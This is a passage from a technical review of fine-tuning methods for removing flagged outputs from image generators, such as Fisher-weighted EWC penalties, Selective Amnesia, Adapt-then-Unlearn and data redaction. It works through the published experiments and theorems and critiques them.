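2. Compute the gradient of log pθ(x) at θ0, which gives one number per weight.
3. Square each number.
4. Repeat for many outputs and average the squares.

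For a diffusion model, Heng and Soh use the gradient of the evidence lower bound in place of the intractable log-likelihood.

To compute the Fisher for a weight, the gradient on each output must be squared before averaging. Suppose a weight's gradients on four outputs are 3, −1, −3 and 1. The average of the squares is 5, but the square of the average is zero. Training software normally returns the average gradient of a whole batch, so it is easy to square the average by mistake. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) reports that popular software libraries do this, and that it is probably the most used version in research on continual learning, where a network learns one task after another. When outputs are drawn from the model, squaring the average gradient of a batch of 128 gives on average 1/128 of the correct value.

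The second variation uses the training data's correct answers in place of the model's own samples, which gives the *empirical Fisher*. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture curvature and is unlikely to meet the conditions for doing so in practice. The effect on EWC seems smaller than their argument suggests. In van de Ven's tests, a classifier learned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, two classes at a time.

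| How the Fisher was computed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exactly, on all training images | 84.9% |
| Exactly, on 500 images | 84.6% |
| One label per image, sampled from the model | 83.8% |
| Correct labels (empirical Fisher) | 83.3% |
| Correct labels, averaged in batches before squaring | 83.4% |
| No penalty | 69.5% |

Apart from the run with no penalty, these are averages over 30 runs with standard errors of about 0.7, so the last three versions are indistinguishable. But Van de Ven tuned λ separately for each version. On a simpler set of digits, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did, and he warns against copying λ from another paper. The exact calculation sums over every possible output, which is easy with ten labels but impossible with images, so generative models have to rely on sampling.

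A badly computed Fisher can make the penalty negligible without anyone noticing. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), the EWC penalty was about one ten-thousandth of the training loss when the researchers computed the Fisher after training had converged. They attributed this to vanishing gradients and computed the Fisher early in training instead. But their formula squares gradients of the training loss over whole batches, which vanish at convergence, while gradients of the log-probability of single outputs sampled from the model generally don't. Sampling outputs this way, or using a larger λ, would have been a better remedy, because an operator who receives a finished model can't return to an earlier stage of its training.

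A developer who trained the model with the Adam optimiser may already have a usable estimate of the Fisher, because Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients. *Fishers for Free* (2025) uses this average in place of the Fisher in EWC, and both worked significantly better than an unweighted penalty. The average needs rescaling because it is computed from batches, and it usually isn't released with the weights.

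Applying EWC directly to the weights of a low-rank adapter would leave one of its two thin matrices unprotected. The other matrix normally starts at zero so that the adapter initially leaves the model unchanged, but this makes the first matrix's gradient zero, and therefore its Fisher information too. Computing the Fisher information for the full weight matrix and penalising the product of the two adapter matrices avoids this problem.

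### What the estimate leaves out

Dropping the off-diagonal entries ignores how weights act together. Suppose two weights each have a Fisher value of 1, and the entry for the pair is 0.9. Moving both up by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of about 0.019. Moving one up and the other down by 0.1 gives 0.001, because the effects nearly cancel. The diagonal estimate is 0.01 in both cases. If a thousand weights all push the outputs in the same direction, moving them together can give a KL divergence up to a thousand times the diagonal estimate.

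The diagonal approximation of the Fisher matrix seems to work badly for diffusion models. In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) computed the whole matrix for a small diffusion model trained on handwritten digits. The relative error of the diagonal approximation was close to 1.0 at every noise level, the same error as replacing the matrix with zeros. The diagonal therefore misses most of the matrix, though it may still be useful if it ranks the weights correctly.

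Their explanation is that gradients from different images point in almost the same direction when the noise is heavy. A noisy image is then nearly all noise, so predicting the noise comes down to copying a scaled version of the input, and every image gives much the same correction. If μ is the average gradient, the Fisher matrix is close to a multiple of μμᵀ. Wang and colleagues therefore use the penalty

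(λ/2) · c · (μᵀ(θ − θ0))²

where c is a single number estimated from the gradients. This costs no more than the diagonal version, but it penalises movement in only one direction. Any change at right angles to μ is free.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to play an Atari game and then added random noise to its weights. The network tolerated noise better when the noise was concentrated in weights with low Fisher values, so the diagonal does contain information about importance. But when they added noise only to weights that should have had no effect according to the Fisher, the score fell just as much. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

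The other assumption is that the move is small, but thorough removal requires a large one. In the generator that produces type D a tenth of the time, with one adjustable score per type, D's score has a Fisher value of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Lowering the score by 0.1 gives a true KL divergence of 0.00044, and the estimate is 0.00045. Lowering it by 10 makes D appear about once in 200,000 outputs, which is almost exactly the ideal result. The true divergence KL(new‖original) is 0.105, but the estimate is 4.5, so a quadratic penalty would penalise this harmless change about 43 times too heavily.

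Part of that resistance comes from including the flagged outputs when estimating the Fisher information. In this example, the D samples account for nine-tenths of the Fisher value of D's score, and leaving them out lowers it from 0.09 to 0.01. The result is no longer strictly the Fisher information, but it better reflects what the operator wants to protect. The operator can already identify the samples to drop from the reviewers' labels.

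### Selective Amnesia

Heng and Soh built Selective Amnesia on EWC. Their method starts from a named concept, such as the class label "airplane" or the prompt "Brad Pitt", rather than from flags on individual outputs.

Let U be the unwanted data and K the data to keep. The original model learned from both, and Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ|U, K) = log p(U|θ) + log p(θ|K) + constant

Rearranging gives the posterior with the unwanted data removed:

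log p(θ|K) = −log p(U|θ) + log p(θ|U, K) + constant

Maximising the first term on the right is gradient ascent on the unwanted data. The second term is the posterior of the original model, which the Laplace approximation turns into an EWC penalty. So gradient ascent with an EWC penalty approximates retraining without the unwanted data.

The approximation matters more here than when EWC protects old tasks. In the exact formula, weights that make U extremely unlikely greatly increase the first term, but they decrease the second by exactly as much because the original posterior also contains log p(U|θ). Replacing the second term with a parabola breaks this cancellation, so the objective rewards making U ever less likely.

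The formula also contains no training on what the model should keep, which is why Heng and Soh added replay. Some models give only a lower bound on the likelihood, and training can lower that bound without lowering the likelihood itself. If an image's log-likelihood is −100 and the bound is −105, training can push the bound down to −200 while the log-likelihood stays at −100.

Heng and Soh demonstrated this with a variational autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses images into short codes and a decoder that turns codes back into images. The gap measures the encoder's error in inferring the code behind an image, so training can lower the bound by making the encoder less accurate. When they tried to remove the digit 0 by lowering the bound, the model kept generating zeros and its other digits got much worse.

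### Training towards a replacement

They solve this by choosing a *surrogate distribution* q over the outputs the model should produce for the unwanted concept, and raising the likelihood of those outputs. For "airplane" they used random pixels, and for "Brad Pitt" pictures of an anonymous middle-aged man. The lower bound is no longer a problem because the method raises it, as ordinary training does.

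Theorem 1 in their paper justifies the switch. Let p be the original distribution of outputs for the unwanted concept, and assume that the original model matches p exactly. Let θq be the weights that maximise the likelihood of the surrogate. Then, averaged over outputs x from p,

average of log p(x|θq) ≤ average of log p(x|θ0)

Samples from the original output distribution p have their highest average log-likelihood under p itself. If the fine-tuned model exactly matches the surrogate distribution q, that average falls by KL(p‖q), so a surrogate further from the original outputs gives stronger removal.

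The theorem promises less than it might appear to. It concerns an average, so some unwanted images could become more likely. A surrogate that differs only slightly from p would satisfy it with hardly any removal. It also describes the optimum for the surrogate term alone, and the method trains on that term together with two others. The full objective, to be maximised, is

average of log pθ(x|unwanted concept) for x from q
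− (λ/2) Σ Fi (θi − θ0,i)²
+ average of log pθ(x|other concepts) for x from the original model

with lower bounds in place of the log-likelihoods. The unwanted images have dropped out altogether. What began as gradient ascent has become ordinary training on accepted outputs, attached to the prompts that used to give unwanted ones.

The last approach is *generative replay*, which Hanul Shin and colleagues introduced in 2017 to help classifiers remember old tasks by training them on samples from a generative model. Here the original model supplies the samples, so the method needs no training data. Replay is also a form of output penalty. For samples from p0, the average of log pθ(x) equals −KL(p0‖pθ) plus a constant, so raising this average brings the new model closer to the original. The KL divergence in this direction becomes infinite if the new model can no longer produce one of the original's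 outputs. Selective Amnesia avoids this problem by replaying only the concepts to be kept. An operator working from flags would have to remove the flagged samples from the replay set for the same reason.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Heng and Soh removed airplanes from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. They generated 5,000 images from the original model, used them for both the Fisher estimate and the replay, and fine-tuned for 20,000 steps. FID, precision and recall compare generated images of the other nine classes with real photographs. Precision measures how realistic the generated images are, and recall measures how varied they are. The last column is the average probability of "airplane" that a separate classifier gives to images generated with the airplane label.

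| Model | FID | Precision | Recall | Probability of airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.67 | 0.390 | 0.788 | 0.979 |
| Trained from scratch on nine classes | 9.46 | 0.399 | 0.783 | – |
| λ = 1 | 19.3 | 0.286 | 0.770 | 0.700 |
| λ = 10 | 9.08 | 0.412 | 0.767 | 0.156 |
| λ = 50 | 8.41 | 0.428 | 0.760 | 0.142 |
| λ = 100 | 8.33 | 0.429 | 0.758 | 0.235 |
| λ = 10, no replay | 126 | 0.030 | 0.268 | 0.737 |

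Without replay, the model's images degraded badly even with the Fisher penalty. With replay, raising λ from 1 to 10 halved the FID. Heng and Soh conclude that replay is crucial and that the Fisher term mainly preserves the realism of the images. They did not test an unweighted penalty, so it is unclear whether the Fisher values helped or whether any penalty for moving away from the original weights would have worked as well.

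At λ = 10 and above, the fine-tuned model has a better FID than the original. It has still drifted, because its pictures became more realistic and less varied. Heng and Soh suspect slight overfitting to the replay images. A simpler explanation may be that they generated those images with guidance, a sampling technique that tends to trade variety for realism.

The probability of an airplane rises from λ = 50 to λ = 100, as expected from a stronger penalty. But the weakest penalty removed the least, which is the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. Heng and Soh do not explain this.

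The measurement may be partly responsible. The model was supposed to produce random pixels for "airplane", and Heng and Soh expected the classifier to give such pictures a probability near 0.1 for every class. But the classifier had trained only on photographs, and a classifier can be very confident about images unlike its training data. The run without replay fits this explanation, since the classifier still gave "airplane" a probability of 0.737 when the pictures were wrecked. Heng and Soh also say that the differences between samples at λ = 1 and λ = 10 are not immediately obvious to the eye.

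Training may also have gone wrong at λ = 1. The network uses mostly the same weights to produce noise for one label and photographs for the other nine. With such a weak penalty on moving the weights, updates for the noise could spoil the photographs, and updates for the photographs could bring the airplanes back. The poor FID at λ = 1 supports this. There is only one result per setting, so some of the pattern could be chance. An operator who lowers λ to get more thorough removal should check that removal has improved.

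Results on two other sets of images were similar. On STL-10, which has larger photographs, the probability of an airplane fell from 0.987 to 0.019, but FID rose from 14.5 to 18.0 and recall fell from 0.796 to 0.713. Heng and Soh attribute the worse FID and recall to the small number of replay images. On handwritten digits, the probability of a 0 fell from 0.967 to 0.058.

### How much the Fisher term adds to replay

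Wang and colleagues' experiments separate the two ingredients more cleanly. Their diffusion models learned new classes in stages (five for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet) and had to retain the earlier ones. The replay used *distillation*, which trains the new model to match the old model's noise predictions on the old model's samples. The table gives the final FID, averaged over all stages.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
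|---|---|---|
| Diagonal EWC alone | 128.6 | 86.1 |
| Rank-1 EWC alone | 120.0 | 74.3 |
| Distillation alone | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Distillation and diagonal EWC | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Distillation and rank-1 EWC | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| Training on all classes at once | 23.3 | 11.7 |

Adding diagonal EWC to distillation made the average FID worse on both sets, while adding the rank-1 version improved it substantially. On ImageNet, diagonal EWC reduced forgetting after each stage, but the models also learned the new classes less well. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the diagonal version, because the researchers report a single penalty strength of 15,000 for all tasks, and a strength that suits one penalty may not suit the other.

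This is a reason to doubt that diagonal EWC contributes much in Selective Amnesia, though not a decisive one. Learning a series of new classes takes larger weight changes than removing one concept, and the Laplace approximation gets worse as the weights move further from the original. Nobody seems to have tried the rank-1 penalty on removal. It could interfere with removal, because if all images give nearly the same gradient at high noise, the penalty protects the same direction in which training on a flagged image moves the weights. Removal would then have to come from the lower noise levels, where images differ more.

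### Removing celebrities and nudity

Heng and Soh also applied their method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, with λ = 50. To remove Brad Pitt, they generated 1,000 images from the prompt "a middle aged man" and trained the model to produce images like those when a prompt names him. They did the same for Angelina Jolie with "a middle aged woman". They then generated 1,000 images of each celebrity from 50 prompts and ran a celebrity detector on them. They compared their method with Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which steers generation without changing the weights, and Erasing Stable Diffusion (ESD), which fine-tunes the model away from a prompt.

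| Model | Pitt: probability if a face is found | Pitt: images without a face | Jolie: probability if a face is found | Jolie: images without a face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.606 | 10.4% | 0.738 | 11.7% |
| SLD | 0.005 | 14.1% | 0.033 | 11.9% |
| ESD | 0.020 | 34.7% | 0.034 | 32.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.075 | 5.8% | 0.077 | 4.4% |

Selective Amnesia removed the likeness least completely but was the best at still drawing a person. A few high-scoring images account for most of its average, and Heng and Soh judged that four of the five highest-scoring "Brad Pitt" images could not be mistaken for him. They think SLD scores so well partly because its faces are distorted. As a side effect of the surrogate, the fine-tuned model left out faces less often than the original did, because a model trained on portraits tends to draw portraits, even for a prompt that might have called for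 a distant figure.

For nudity, they trained the model to respond to "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" with pictures of "a person wearing clothes". They used an automatic detector to count exposed body parts in images generated from I2P, a public set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and in 1,000 images generated from the prompt "a photo of a naked person". These totals cover all the body parts they list, including feet and armpits.

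| Model | I2P prompts | "A photo of a naked person" |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 809 | 3,845 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, trained on filtered data | 555 | 2,785 |
| SLD | 204 | 1,363 |
| ESD | 133 | 254 |
| Selective Amnesia | 292 | 768 |

Selective Amnesia removed 80 per cent of the detections when the prompt asked for nudity by name, but only 64 per cent on I2P. The I2P prompts that still produced nudity generally didn't mention it, but named artists or styles associated with it. Training on four words evidently didn't stop all other prompts from producing the same kind of pictures. Of the 16 images the detector flagged for female genitalia in Selective Amnesia's output, 6 showed none.

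Heng and Soh accept that their method works better on specific concepts than on broad ones such as nudity. They list other limits:

- The Fisher estimate is expensive for diffusion models, because the lower bound is a sum over all the denoising steps. The celebrity runs took about 20 hours on four A6000 graphics cards, though two cards and six hours gave similar results in early tests.
- Somebody has to choose the surrogate by hand.
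- Removal can spill over to similar people. After the removal of Angelina Jolie, pictures of Jennifer Aniston changed slightly, while those of Oprah Winfrey and Jackie Chan hardly changed.

Training only the layers where the prompt enters the network prevented the spill-over to Aniston. But the removal then worked less well on prompts that imply Jolie without naming her, such as one for the film *Maleficent*, in which she plays the title role. Heng and Soh show only sample images for other celebrities and give no general measure of damage to Stable Diffusion.

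*Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) combines Fisher weighting with matched pairs of unsafe and safe images. The pairs are a natural source of surrogates because each safe image resembles the unsafe image it replaces.

Selective Amnesia can use flags on individual outputs if the model takes prompts. The operator collects the prompts that produced flagged images and uses the accepted images for those prompts as the surrogate. If 5 per cent of the images for a prompt are flagged, the other 95 per cent are a sample from the ideal distribution. A generator without prompts has no label to attach a surrogate to. Training it on its own accepted outputs still aims at the ideal distribution, but when flagged outputs are rare, the accepted set is almost the same as what the model already produces, so the training pushes the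 model only weakly away from them.

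## Moving a GAN away from flagged images in two stages

Tiwary and colleagues designed Adapt-then-Unlearn, the method used in the hat example, for GANs that take no prompts, such as StyleGAN2. It pushes the weights away from those of a bad model, unlike L2-SP and EWC, which pull them towards a good model.

The first stage trains copies of the generator until they generate only unwanted images. The second stage trains the original generator on the accepted images and adds a *repulsion term* to the loss, which gets smaller as the generator's weights move away from those of the copies. The method needs the generator, its discriminator and the labels, but none of the training data.

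### Training a generator to draw only hats

Stage 1 is ordinary GAN training with the flagged images in place of real photographs. The discriminator learns to give faces with hats high scores, and the generator learns to draw them. At the 2.1 per cent rate that Moon and colleagues found for hats, a batch of 1,000 images would contain only about 21 such faces. A generator trained on so few images can easily copy them, so Tiwary and colleagues add an EWC penalty with λ set to 500 million. Their paper prints the penalty without the square on the weight changes, which is almost certainly a misprint. The unsquared sum falls without limit as the weights decrease, so it would reward drift in that direction. Tiwary and colleagues estimate the Fisher values by scoring the flagged images with the discriminator, as Yijun Li and colleagues did in 2020 when adapting GANs to small sets of images.

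Stage 1 ends with weights θN that produce only unwanted images. The researchers train several copies this way, but the formulas below are for a single copy.

### Extrapolation in weight space

The original generator draws some hats, and the generator with weights θN draws nothing else. Moving from θN to θ0 therefore makes hats rarer, and continuing in the same direction might remove them:

θ = θ0 + s(θ0 − θN)

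If a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.56 in the hat generator, s = 1 sets it to 0.44 without further training. The idea builds on work by Anton Cherepkov and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that some directions in a GAN's weights correspond to visible features.

Extrapolation removed 94.35 per cent of hats, as many as the full method, but it lowered image quality, raising FID from 5.3 to 12.18. Extrapolation also changed features nobody had flagged. Bangs (a fringe) are more common on women in the celebrity photographs, so extrapolating away from bangs made the generator produce more images of men.

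In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe report another weakness of the general approach. Subtracting the changes made by training a model on unwanted data works well only with carefully chosen training settings, which take a lot of validation to find. They merge copies of the model trained with different settings instead of searching for the best copy.

### Three ways to repel the weights

Stage 2 starts again from θ0 and minimises the adversarial loss plus γ times a repulsion term. The accepted images now serve as the real ones. If d is the distance between θ and θN, Tiwary and colleagues try three repulsion terms:

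| Repulsion term | Formula | Slope at d = 1 | Slope at d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative squared distance | −d² | 2 | 6 |
| Inverse squared distance | 1/d² | 2 | 0.07 |
| Exponential | exp(−αd²), with α = 1 | 0.74 | 0.0007 |

The slope of each term is the rate at which it falls as d grows, so it gives the strength of the push. All three terms push the weights directly away from θN. At the first step this is also the direction of extrapolation, but after that the adversarial loss can steer the weights towards values that still produce good images.

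With the negative squared distance, the push gets stronger as the weights move away, and nothing in the objective is guaranteed to stop it. Given an ideal discriminator, the worst possible generator's adversarial loss is only 2 log 2 (about 1.39) higher than a perfect generator's. With γ = 1, moving from d = 1 to d = 2 lowers the repulsion term by 3. Even the worst generator at distance 2 would therefore have a lower total loss than a perfect one at distance 1. As with gradient ascent, the operator has to stop training before the generator is ruined.

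The inverse and exponential terms can't fall below zero, and their push fades with distance, much as the push in negative preference optimisation fades when a flagged answer becomes unlikely. The exponential term fades so fast that α must be chosen carefully. If each of 25 million weights differs by 0.001 from its value in θN, then d = 5. With α = 1, the slope there is about 10⁻¹⁰, so the term would have almost no effect and stage 2 would reduce to training on accepted images. With α = 0.01, the slope is 0.08. The push is strongest at d = 1/√(2α), so α sets how far from θN it reaches. Tiwary and colleagues used values of α between 0.001 and 0.1, which put the peak at distances between about 2 and 22.

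### What the experiments found

Tiwary and colleagues published the final version of their work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They trained StyleGAN2 on three sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), faces of cats, dogs and wild animals (AFHQ), and celebrity faces (CelebA-HQ). The set-up was otherwise that of the hat example, with one classifier both labelling the generated images and counting the unwanted ones after fine-tuning. The results are averages over three runs. For hats, they were:

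| Method | Hats removed | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch on hatless photographs | 98.7% | 6.35 |
| Accepted images with an EWC penalty | 74.1% | 9.06 |
| Accepted images alone | 84.7% | 9.66 |
| Extrapolation | 94.35% | 12.18 |
| Inverse repulsion | 94.0% | 11.31 |
| Negative squared repulsion | 94.0% | 9.60 |
| Exponential repulsion | 94.4% | 9.45 |

Training on accepted images alone accounted for most of the drop in hats. That is surprising, because removing the few faces with hats leaves a set much like the original output. The drop probably happens because hats now appear only on generated faces, so the discriminator can learn that a hat is a sure sign of a fake, however rare hats are. GANs trained on about a thousand images also tend to lose rare features, flagged or not, which would further reduce the number of hats.

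Adding exponential repulsion removed about 10 points more for both hats and bangs. FID for bangs got worse by 0.66, and the small improvement for hats is well within the variation between runs. The EWC penalty kept FID slightly lower than training on accepted images alone but left many more hats, as expected when a penalty holds the weights near θ0.

Much of the loss in quality occurs before any repulsion. Even the run with an EWC penalty had an FID of 9.06, against 6.35 for the generator trained from scratch. A shortage of good images explains part of this. When the researchers used labelled photographs from the data sets instead of generated images, the FID after removing cats improved from 16.50 to 11.88, slightly better than the 12.45 of a generator trained from scratch without cats. After removing bangs, it improved only from 11.16 to 10.04, well above the 7.58 achieved by training from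 scratch.

Results on the other data sets were similar but less consistent. With exponential repulsion, the method removed between 95 and 99 per cent of the digits 1, 4 and 8. It removed 96 per cent of cats but only 79 per cent of dogs. Extrapolation removed 82 per cent of dogs, but its FID was 25.5, compared with 9.3 for exponential repulsion.

The slopes don't predict which repulsion term works best. The negative squared distance did not diverge in these experiments, presumably because training stopped soon enough, and it nearly matched the exponential term on hats and bangs. The inverse term fades with distance but removed less than the other two for bangs, baldness and eyeglasses. The exponential term was the best overall, but it also had the most room for tuning. The researchers chose γ from 0.1, 1 and 10 for the first two terms. For the exponential term, they varied γ between 10 and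 500 and also adjusted α.

### Why distance from bad weights guarantees little

Tiwary and colleagues support the method with a theorem that treats the weights as random. It assumes that the weights of the fine-tuned generator follow a Gaussian distribution centred on θP, the weights to be learned, and that the weights of generators of unwanted images follow one centred on θN. Every weight has a variance of 1 in both. With an ideal discriminator and the negative squared distance, stage 2 then minimises

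JSD(ideal images, generated images) − KL(fine-tuned weights ‖ unwanted weights)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence that never exceeds log 2. The inverse term gives a similar objective with 1/KL added. The exponential term replaces KL with the Hellinger divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions.

The proof doesn't show that a generator farther from θN draws fewer hats. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is d²/2, so the second half of the objective is just the squared distance times a constant. (The paper leaves out the ½, which γ can absorb.) Using equal variances also assumes that all weights are equally important, which contradicts the use of EWC in stage 1. Adding random noise with a variance of 1 to every weight of a real generator would very likely ruin its pictures.

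A second result tries to connect weights to images through the data-processing inequality. This general rule says that passing two distributions through the same function can't make them easier to tell apart. Since the generator turns weights into images,

D(images) ≤ D(weights)

for KL, Hellinger and related divergences. A large difference in images therefore requires a large difference in weights. Removal needs the reverse, that a large difference in weights produces a large difference in images, and the inequality doesn't provide that.

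The two-unit network from earlier shows that two sets of weights can be far apart and still produce the same output. If its first set of weights generated only hats, so would the set with the units swapped, yet the two would be far apart under the repulsion term. Fine-tuning can similarly increase this distance by changing many weights that hardly affect the output. As with the evidence lower bound in Selective Amnesia, training can lower the weight-based objective without stopping the model from generating flagged images.

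The evidence for repulsion is experimental. Extrapolating from θ0 directly away from θN removes flagged features, at least at first. The direction from θ0 to θN is probably more useful than the distance between them. Stage 2 starts by moving θ0 in the same direction away from θN, and uses the adversarial loss to correct the images.

### Adding a pull towards the original

Stage 2 has no term that pulls the weights back towards θ0. The generator stays close to the original only because it starts there, trains for a limited time and learns from images that the original produced. The accepted images do act as an output penalty, since the adversarial loss is lowest when the generator matches the ideal distribution. But the discriminator has only about a thousand images from which to estimate the distance to that distribution, few enough for it to memorise.

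Adding a squared weight penalty would be a natural remedy. Without the adversarial loss, a generator with both a pull and a push would minimise

(λ/2) ‖θ − θ0‖² − γ ‖θ − θN‖²

Setting the gradient to zero gives

θ = θ0 + [2γ / (λ − 2γ)] (θ0 − θN)

This is the extrapolation formula with s = 2γ/(λ − 2γ). With λ = 10 and γ = 1, the weights settle a quarter of the way beyond θ0. If λ is 2γ or less, the pull is too weak and there is no minimum. A strong enough pull would therefore stop the negative squared term from driving the weights away indefinitely, and the adversarial loss could then improve on plain extrapolation. None of the runs that Tiwary and colleagues report combines the pull with the negative squared term.

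### Removing more than retraining does

For three of the four facial features, Adapt-then-Unlearn with exponential repulsion removed more than training a new generator on photographs without the feature:

| Feature | Removed by training from scratch | FID | Removed by Adapt-then-Unlearn | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hats | 98.7% | 6.35 | 94.4% | 9.45 |
| Bangs | 84.5% | 7.58 | 90.5% | 11.16 |
| Baldness | 72.1% | 7.18 | 94.0% | 11.07 |
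| Eyeglasses | 58.6% | 6.50 | 93.6% | 9.66 |

A generator trained on photographs without eyeglasses should produce almost no faces with them, yet the classifier still counted 41 for every 100 from the original generator. Some of the training photographs may have been mislabelled. More likely, many of those 41 faces have no glasses, and the classifier mistakes something else for them, such as shadows around the eyes. Its accuracy was about 92 per cent across all the facial features it had learned, so it could still produce many false positives for a rare one.

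If so, perfect removal would score about 59 per cent. To reach 93.6, a generator must also stop producing most of the bare faces that the classifier misclassifies. Adapt-then-Unlearn could have learned to do this, because the same classifier had put those faces in the flagged set.

Tiwary and colleagues also measured the FID between each fine-tuned generator and the one trained from scratch. For eyeglasses, it was 9.84 with exponential repulsion and 6.56 with training on accepted images under an EWC penalty. The second method was therefore closer to the retrained generator, although its removal score was only 46.5 per cent, half that of exponential repulsion. An operator who wants the result of retraining should compare removal rates with the rate that retraining reaches, if anyone has measured it, instead of aiming for 100 per cent.

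### Showing flagged images to the discriminator as fakes

Adapt-then-Unlearn uses the flagged images only to find θN. The data redaction method of Kong and Chaudhuri uses them directly, by training the discriminator to reject them. Its real images are the training photographs outside the flagged region Ω. Its fake images are a mixture:

p_fake = λ · p_G + (1 − λ) · p_Ω

Here p_G is the generator's distribution, p_Ω is a distribution over flagged images, and λ lies between 0 and 1. The discriminator is trained to output about 0.9 on real images and 0.1 on fakes, a common technique called label smoothing. A larger λ tends to give better pictures but less thorough removal.

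Kong and Chaudhuri prove that, with ideal networks, the generator's best distribution is the training distribution with Ω removed. Flagged images don't change this target, because the real images already exclude them, but they help train the discriminator. In ordinary GAN training, the discriminator receives a hat only when the generator produces one, so once hats become rare it has few examples from which to learn to reject them. Adding flagged images to the fakes supplies hats at every step.

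The method has three versions. The simplest uses a fixed set of flagged samples. The second uses a yes-or-no checker, such as a person or a program, and works in rounds. After each round, the checker inspects new samples and adds the bad ones to the flagged set, which concentrates training on the kinds of bad samples the generator still produces. The third uses a classifier's gradients to guide the discriminator. All three worked about equally well on DCGAN, a small, early image generator that takes 200 epochs (passes through the training data) to train.

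| Data set and class to remove | Share of outputs before | Share after, simplest version | Epochs of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 0 | 11% | 0.008% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, airplanes | 13% | 0.75% | 30 |
| STL-10, airplanes | 6.2% | 0.09% | 40 |

Redaction also did better than deleting the class and similar images and retraining for 200 epochs. On CIFAR-10, for example, retraining left frogs in 5.8 per cent of outputs with an FID of 49.3, while the classifier version of redaction left them in 0.8 per cent with an FID of 29.6.

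Kong and Chaudhuri then targeted flaws that were absent from the training data, such as ambiguous pictures that look like two objects at once. On CIFAR-10, FID improved from 36.2 to 26.6, but the share of ambiguous pictures fell only from 2.3 to 1.7 per cent. That drop is hardly large enough to explain the improvement in quality, most of which may have come from thirty more epochs of training with label smoothing.

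They also report that images the original discriminator scored as realistic are easier to redact. They measure ease by how far the discriminator's score for an image falls during redaction. A score of 0.9 can fall much further than a score of 0.3, so some of this correlation comes from how they measure ease.

The main drawback is that the method needs the training set. The checker version has to inspect every training image as well as the generated ones, which for CIFAR-10 means 50,000 training images plus 1,000 samples in each of 30 rounds, or 80,000 images in all. A person taking five seconds per image would need 111 hours, so in practice the checker has to be a program.

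Tiwary and colleagues compared Adapt-then-Unlearn with the checker-based method, data redaction, on DCGAN and handwritten digits. Adapt-then-Unlearn removed 98.7 to 99.2 per cent of the unwanted digits, while data redaction removed 96.5 to 98.1 per cent. Adapt-then-Unlearn also had a better FID for the digits 1 and 4 and a practically equal one for 8. These margins are small, the data set is easy, and there is no comparison on StyleGAN2. An operator without training data could probably adapt data redaction by treating accepted generated images as real and flagged images as additional fakes. This would act directly on the outputs and wouldn't depend on distance from θN.

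### Editing along a latent direction

Moon and colleagues start from the latent direction e that adds glasses and train the generator to produce a specified image for each latent code. Their method uses neither the discriminator nor any distance between weights.

Let p be the projection of a code z onto e, which estimates how strongly z calls for glasses, and let t be a threshold based on the average projections of the labelled images. Write G for the generator being fine-tuned and G0 for the original. If e has length 1, the losses are:

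- If p < t, ‖G(z) − G0(z)‖₁. The face should stay as it was.
- If p ≥ t, ‖G(z) − G0(z − (p − t)e)‖₁. The face should become what the original would draw with less of the glasses direction.

The symbol ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences between pixels. If p = 3 and t = 1, the second loss subtracts 2e from the code, which reduces the projection to 1. Another term compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the two pictures, because comparing pixels alone tends to produce blur.

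The first loss is an unusually direct output penalty. It trains the generator to produce the same face as the original generator from the same latent code, whereas the adversarial loss in Adapt-then-Unlearn only trains it to produce faces of the right general kind. The first loss can also use unlimited samples, since the original generator provides a target for every random code.

For StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, a large set of face photographs, the share of faces with hats fell from 2.10 to 0.12 per cent, while FID rose from 21.00 to 24.75. The share with glasses fell from 6.16 to 0.19 per cent, while FID rose from 20.86 to 23.86. These reductions of 94 and 97 per cent are close to those of Adapt-then-Unlearn, but the generators, photographs and classifiers differ, so the results don't show which method is better.

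An ablation on bangs in another face generator, Progressive GAN, tested each term's effect. The original generator produced bangs in 6.74 per cent of faces and had an FID of 48.05. Training only on the second loss cut the share to 0.08 per cent but worsened FID to 52.5. Adding the output penalty raised the share to 0.38 per cent and improved FID to 50.9, and adding the structure term as well improved FID to 49.8. The penalty weakens removal only slightly here because the two losses apply to different latent codes and conflict only through the shared weights.

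Errors in the projection are a more serious problem. If a bearded face falls below the threshold, the first loss trains the generator to keep the beard. This may be why the method was less thorough in a variational autoencoder trained on celebrity faces, where the share of generated faces with beards fell from 7.22 to 2.41 per cent. The share was 1.09 per cent for a comparison model trained without bearded faces.

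The fine-tuned generator can also still produce the feature. Moon and colleagues attacked both generators by nudging latent codes in whatever direction most increased a classifier's score for bangs, then used a second classifier to count the faces with bangs. The attack raised their share from 0.96 to 5.54 per cent in the fine-tuned generator and from 3.54 to 14.28 per cent in the original. Under attack, the fine-tuned generator therefore produced bangs less often than the original did, but more often than the original did without an attack.

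### Diffusion models and later work

Tiwary and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to diffusion models but leave this to future work. This would first require finding out whether directions in a diffusion model's weights correspond to features, as they do in a GAN. Stage 1 would also need a reliable way to adapt a diffusion model to a few flagged images, which the researchers call an open problem.

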